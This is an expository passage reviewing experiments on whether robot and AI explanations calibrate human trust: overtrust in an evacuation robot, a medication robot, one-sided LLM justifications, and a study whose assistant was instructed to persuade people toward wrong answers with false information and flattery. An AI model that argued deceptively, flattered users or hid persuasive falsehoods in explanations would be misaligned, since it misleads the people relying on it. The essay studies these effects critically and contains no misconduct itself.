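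Checking an explanation also takes effort, which often isn't worthwhile. Suppose a hypothetical robot picks the wrong part 2% of the time and each uncaught mistake wastes ten minutes. Checking every explanation would save at most 12 seconds per part on average, so an assembler would lose time by checking if each check took 20 seconds. But an assembler who never checks may not notice when a worn gripper raises the error rate to 10%, and each check could then save up to a minute on average.

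A designer can make this worse without meaning to deceive anyone. Suppose a company tests ten wordings of the same explanation and keeps the one with the highest trust ratings. All ten contain the same information, so the ratings can only select for tone, length and confidence. If the wordings also differ in accuracy, the ratings will favour the accurate ones only to the extent that users can recognise them. Edmonds and colleagues' bottle-opening robot had a related problem because the display that raised trust left out the forces the robot needed to open the hardest bottle.

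Developers who train language models on people's ratings may be doing the same thing on a larger scale. Palod and colleagues suggest this is one reason models write such persuasive justifications, though they did not test it.

### Following a robot that has already failed

People sometimes follow a robot too readily even when it gives no reasons. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, had a robot lead 26 people to a meeting room, guiding half of them badly, and then staged a fire. When artificial smoke filled the corridor and set off an alarm, all 26 took the way out that the robot pointed to.

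*In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a Georgia Tech Research Institute news release about the research, reports that a hidden researcher controlled the robot, which had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. On its bad runs, the robot led people into the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one. In the emergency, it pointed to an exit at the back of the building rather than the marked doorway people had entered through.

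Only 13 of the 26 had seen the robot fail, so the result doesn't mean that everyone would follow such a robot. If a quarter of people would refuse, all 13 would still follow it about 2% of the time. The back exit may also have been a good way out, in which case following the robot was not a mistake. People made clearer mistakes in smaller follow-up studies, in which the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit. Most still did not leave by the safe route they already knew, and some went towards the room although furniture blocked it.

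The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. In their earlier simulations, which lacked a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. Similarly, in the simulated evacuation by Nayyar and colleagues, few people followed a silent robot that had got lost, although a crowd running the other way may also have influenced them. Online studies may therefore underestimate how readily people follow a robot in a real fire. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) describes a system meant to make simulated emergencies more threatening, because physical experiments are hard to run.

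If nearly everyone already follows a robot, an explanation can improve their decisions only by getting some of them to stop following it. A useful message from a robot that had just lost its way might be "I took a wrong turn earlier, and the marked exit is closer." The messages that Nayyar and colleagues tested all encouraged people to follow the robot.

### A robot that contradicts its user's memory

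Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should I Believe?*, studied a slower decision. They showed 176 people a video of a household healthcare robot, filmed from the user's point of view. The robot says it is 4 p.m. and time for the user's medication, but the user remembers the time as 5 p.m.

In half of the videos, the robot repeated its information. In the other half, it explained the discrepancy using its records, which showed that the schedule had been changed on an iPad through the family's shared account. Participants then said what they would do in the user's place.

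| | Robot's time | Remembered time | No medication or other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61 | 22 | 5 |
| Explanation from the records | 52 | 31 | 5 |

Most people in both groups followed the robot. The share was slightly lower in the group that received an explanation, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.183).

The explanation changed what people thought had happened. Without it, 50% said the most likely cause was a mistake by the user, such as misremembering the time, and under 5% thought someone else had changed the schedule. With it, 22% blamed the user and 35% thought someone else had made a change. The explanation led many people to suspect the robot's data instead of the user's memory, yet most of them still took the medicine when the robot said to.

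Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues call this a tendency towards overtrust, but the robot may have been right. For example, a partner might have updated the schedule after talking to a doctor. The participants also had no memory of their own to defend, only that of a fictional user in a video. The study does show that a faithful explanation may do little to establish whether the robot is right. The robot could report truthfully that someone had changed the schedule, but the user needed to know who, and whether a doctor had agreed. The robot would have given the same truthful explanation if a child had changed the schedule while playing, or if an abusive partner had changed it on purpose.

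### Arguments for a wrong answer

Neither of these experiments tested a robot that argued for a wrong decision. Researchers have studied that more directly with AI advisers that have no body. Applying their results to robots is an inference, because a robot's partner may see it drop a cup or drive into a wall, while a chatbot's reader sees only text. Still, a robot that uses a language model to explain itself produces the same kind of text.

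For their experiment with exam problems, Palod and colleagues recruited secondary-school graduates who knew enough science to follow an argument about a problem but not enough to solve it. The table shows the share of responses in each of the five groups that rated the explanation helpful for understanding how the model reached its answer.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | Rated helpful |
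|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | – |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 64.0% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

People found the one-sided arguments the most helpful, although a different model had written them afterwards without access to how the first model had reached its answer. People who read them also accepted the largest number of wrong answers.

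The abstract goes further, calling reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuasive but not informative. The figures don't support this for traces. People who read traces accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. They were also as accurate overall as people who read both sides. For one-sided arguments, the increase in accepted wrong answers was too small to rule out chance.

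The experiment is better evidence that people struggle to use explanations they can't check. The two most successful groups judged only 60.4% of answers correctly, when guessing would have given 50%.

### Explanations that people barely read

Sometimes people accept advice without reading the reasons. The 283 people in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, before and after seeing an AI program's suggestion. Depending on the group, the suggestion came either alone or with highlighting, a bar chart or text showing which facts about the student had influenced it.

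The researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong option inside an explanation shown to some participants. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% did not follow the instruction. A few may have read it and refused to give an answer they knew was wrong. It also appeared in the easiest task, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so people had little reason to read on. But in 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation, which also suggests skimming.

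Skimming did not obviously make people less accurate. They were right 75.1% of the time when they made their final choice in under two seconds, compared with 66.8% when they took more than 20 seconds. Harder cases probably took longer, so this doesn't mean that reading was harmful. Accuracy rose from 65.5% before the AI's suggestion to 72.3% after it, close to the AI's own 73%. These figures include people who saw no explanation, so much of the gain may have come from the suggestion alone.

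The AI's suggestions also misled people in this experiment, where the rate of warranted trust was 48% and the rate of overtrust was 34%. People gained overall because the AI was right more often than they were, and only partly because they could spot its mistakes.

### An assistant that keeps being wrong

A person who works with the same robot every day should learn how far to believe it. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested whether this happens with a language model assistant in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). Participants answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with the assistant. The researchers had instructed the assistant to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as possible, including with false information. They warned participants that the assistant might be wrong and told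 them to think critically.

In the first experiment, participants learned the right answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, which they had been unsure about, they adopted the assistant's answer 95% of the time if it had been right on the first four questions and 61% of the time if it had been wrong on all four. About 40% would have switched by chance alone. Many participants still believed the assistant that had been wrong, even though they rated how often it said something wrong at 5.6 out of 7.

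In a second experiment without feedback, the assistant's record made no difference. People adopted its answer 90% of the time when it had always been right and 89% when it had always been wrong.

The third experiment is the most informative, because the researchers randomly assigned 420 people to receive feedback or not. They also made participants much harder to persuade on the last question by using the one each person had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The assistant always argued for the wrong answer to this question. Some participants had a conversation with the assistant, while others saw only a one-line hint naming one answer as correct. The table shows how many gave up their correct answer.

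| The assistant's record on the first four questions | After a conversation | After a bare hint |
|---|---|---|
| Always right, with feedback | 67% | 25% |
| Always wrong, with feedback | 21% | 6% |
| Always right, no feedback | 38% | 19% |
| Always wrong, no feedback | 48% | 16% |

Feedback cut the influence of the consistently wrong assistant from 48% to 21%. That 21% was not significantly above the chance level of about 3% (p = 0.067), but the group had only about 50 people, so the test could easily have missed a real effect. Together with the 61% in the first experiment, this result suggests that feedback reduces a bad adviser's influence without eliminating it.

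Feedback made the previously accurate assistant more likely to mislead people. After seeing that it had been right four times, 67% of people gave up a correct answer on its advice, compared with 38% of those who had no feedback. It is reasonable to trust an adviser with a perfect record, but people can't tell from past successes which recommendation will be the first wrong one. This matters for robots because good ones are nearly always right, so people have reason to trust them even when they are wrong.

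Across all groups, 42% of people gave up a correct answer after a conversation, compared with 17% after a bare hint, and the difference shows how much the arguments themselves contributed. In conversations from all four experiments, the assistant's odds of success were about two and a half times higher when it flattered the person in its first message. Jones and colleagues point out that they did not vary flattery at random, so it may not have caused the higher odds.

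In the fourth experiment, language models persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. The models' messages were about four times as long and contained far more mathematics. This fits the idea that people take detail as a sign of competence, though the models differed from the human advisers in many other ways.

An ordinary robot would not have instructions to mislead its partner, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to a prediction. They are most relevant to a robot whose language model receives a wrong decision and has to justify it, because that model would also be arguing for a conclusion it hadn't reached itself.

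### Can explanations calibrate trust at all?

Afroogh and colleagues argue that explanations do not guide people towards the right level of trust, and that experts should test and certify AI systems instead. They compare such systems to acetaminophen, a painkiller that doctors prescribe because trials show it works, although nobody fully understands how.

Their argument concerns post-hoc explanations of complex neural networks. These explanations typically come from a second, simpler model that approximates the network. A complete and faithful explanation would be too complicated for most users, but a simple one omits or misstates part of what the network did, and users can't tell when that matters. People also take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, so explanations raise trust in wrong decisions as well as right ones.

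The paper also argues that if the simpler model matched the network completely, the network would no longer be a mystery and the simpler model would be unnecessary. If it doesn't match, the argument goes, people need a third model to explain how the two are related, then a fourth, and so on without end. This argument is less convincing, because people can use an imperfect guide without being able to explain its flaws. A driver needs to know how often a map is wrong, but not how the map-maker simplified the roads. A tester can measure how often an explanation is wrong, too.

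The empirical claim is more serious, but some of the evidence for it is weaker than it appears. Afroogh and colleagues cite a study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI program with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. They don't report how much the same program lowered accuracy without explanations, so the figure shows that the explanations didn't prevent the drop, but not that they contributed to it.

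The scout robot's explanations are also evidence against the claim. They appear to have improved calibration, since people accepted fewer of the robot's wrong recommendations and more of its right ones. The argument doesn't cover these explanations, because they came from the robot's own planning model rather than an approximation, but they show that the argument can't apply to every robot.

Heatmaps are a more direct test because the paper specifically criticises them. It says they tell a radiologist nothing new, since a good heatmap only highlights a lesion the radiologist has already found. In experiments by Senoner and colleagues, heatmaps helped factory workers overrule the program's errors, which contradicts the criticism. The results for radiologists partly support it, because heatmaps did not help them overrule errors, although their overall accuracy rose.

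Even Jones and colleagues found that people respond to content when they know something about the subject. Among people who were 90% confident in their first answer, the assistant was about 17 points more successful arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. Among those who were 50% confident, the advantage was about one point.

The evidence suggests that an explanation helps people tell right decisions from wrong ones when they can compare it with something they see or know. Otherwise, it tends to raise or lower their trust in right and wrong decisions alike. The claim that explanations cannot calibrate trust is therefore too strong. Even if engineers had shown that a reasoning trace controls a robot's movements, the robot's partner would still need a way to check whether the trace was true.

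Certification can't replace this kind of check either. An expert can certify that a robot identifies screws correctly 98% of the time, but the assembler still has to deal with the other 2%.

### Giving reasons on both sides

Including the case against a decision can make an explanation less one-sided. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, only this kind of explanation clearly improved both acceptance rates. People accepted right answers about seven percentage points more often, and wrong answers about seven points less often, than when they saw the answer alone. If each judgement is treated as independent, a seven-point fall in accepted wrong answers would occur by chance about three times in ten, so the result is promising but needs repeating.

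The benefit also depends on how often the machine is wrong. Half of the answers in the experiment were wrong, and people judged them equally accurately with two-sided arguments and with reasoning traces. If people accepted answers at the same rates from a machine that was right 95% of the time, they would judge 67% correctly with two-sided arguments and 74% with traces, because the objections would mostly lead them to reject correct answers. For a reliable robot, two-sided arguments are therefore best kept for decisions where a mistake would be serious, such as whether to enter a building without protection.

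Reading both sides may not help people who already know the answer. Participants who said they knew it judged correctly 80.0% of the time when they saw only the answer and 61.5% when they read both sides. The researchers chose the problems to be too hard for the participants, so there can't have been many people in this group, and the difference may be due to chance.

Researchers have tried something similar with the simulated scout robot, whose sensor readings sometimes conflicted with its verdict. People who saw the readings accepted fewer of its wrong recommendations, though that result covers all the readings, not just the conflicting ones. Unlike the objections in the exam experiment, the scout's appeared only when its sensor readings conflicted. That is an advantage because a language model can write an objection to any decision, and a partner who hears one every time will soon stop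 listening.

### Stating uncertainty

The best evidence on stated uncertainty also comes from the scout robot, whose confidence figures appear to have halved the share of its wrong recommendations that people accepted. But Palod and colleagues cite an experiment without a robot, by Zhang and colleagues, in which confidence scores calibrated people's trust but did not make their decisions more accurate. When answers had the same score, people could not tell which were right.

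Whether confidence figures help depends partly on what people can do when confidence is low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot makes 100 recommendations with 90% confidence and 100 with 60%, and that these figures are accurate. A partner who accepts them all makes 150 correct decisions. If the partner's own judgement is right 75% of the time, using it in place of the 60% recommendations raises the total to 165. If it is right only 55% of the time, accepting everything is better, and the confidence figures don't improve the result. The scout's partner had an unusually good alternative, because protective gear was the safe choice in any building.

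The figures also have to be accurate, and Palod and colleagues note that language models' stated confidence is often too high, particularly on specialised subjects. A general disclaimer is easier to write but much less useful. Jones and colleagues gave their participants a warning that applied equally to every answer, so it did not help them decide which ones to doubt.

### Asking people to decide first

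People who make a choice before seeing a machine's advice have at least thought about the problem. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* summarises three earlier experiments on this. Fogliato and colleagues found that people who decided first were less likely to agree with an AI program. Green and Chen found that deciding first improved the joint performance of people and AI. Buçinca and colleagues tested three designs that forced people to think, including deciding first. These designs reduced overtrust more than simple explanations did, but people liked them less. The summary doesn't give the size of any of these effects.

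Deciding first is not enough by itself. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, all participants first answered each question and stated their confidence, but many still gave up correct answers. The medication study was similar in that the robot contradicted the user's definite memory of the time, although participants did not have to commit to that memory.

The experiments that had people decide first used AI advisers rather than robots, and the method would suit only some robot tasks. An inspector could mark a part as good or faulty before seeing a robot's verdict. But the scout's partner knows almost nothing about a building before the robot has searched it, so a first guess would add little. Someone in a smoke-filled corridor also has no time to record one.

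### Feedback on past errors

The evidence for feedback is stronger, because Jones and colleagues assigned it at random. Robots often provide feedback without any special design, because a partner sees the dropped cup or finds the wrong screw in the tray. Someone who takes a chatbot's career advice may never learn whether it was good. Everyone in the scout experiment also received feedback, so we can't tell how much it contributed.

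People don't always change their behavior after seeing a robot make errors. Half of the participants in the evacuation experiment by Robinette and colleagues had watched the robot get lost minutes earlier, and they followed it anyway. They may have thought that finding a meeting room and finding an exit were different skills, or the smoke and noise may have left them no time to think.

One version of the scout described what it had learned from a mistake. People followed that version more often, which was sensible because it did improve. A robot that falsely claimed to have learned could gain the same trust.

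A safer kind of feedback would be a count of the robot's past errors. A robot could tell its co-worker, "I have reported this bin empty 20 times, and three of those times it still had screws in it." The co-worker would then know which mistake the robot tends to make. The robot can't produce this count from its own camera, because the camera may be causing the errors, so someone has to look in the bin and record what is there.
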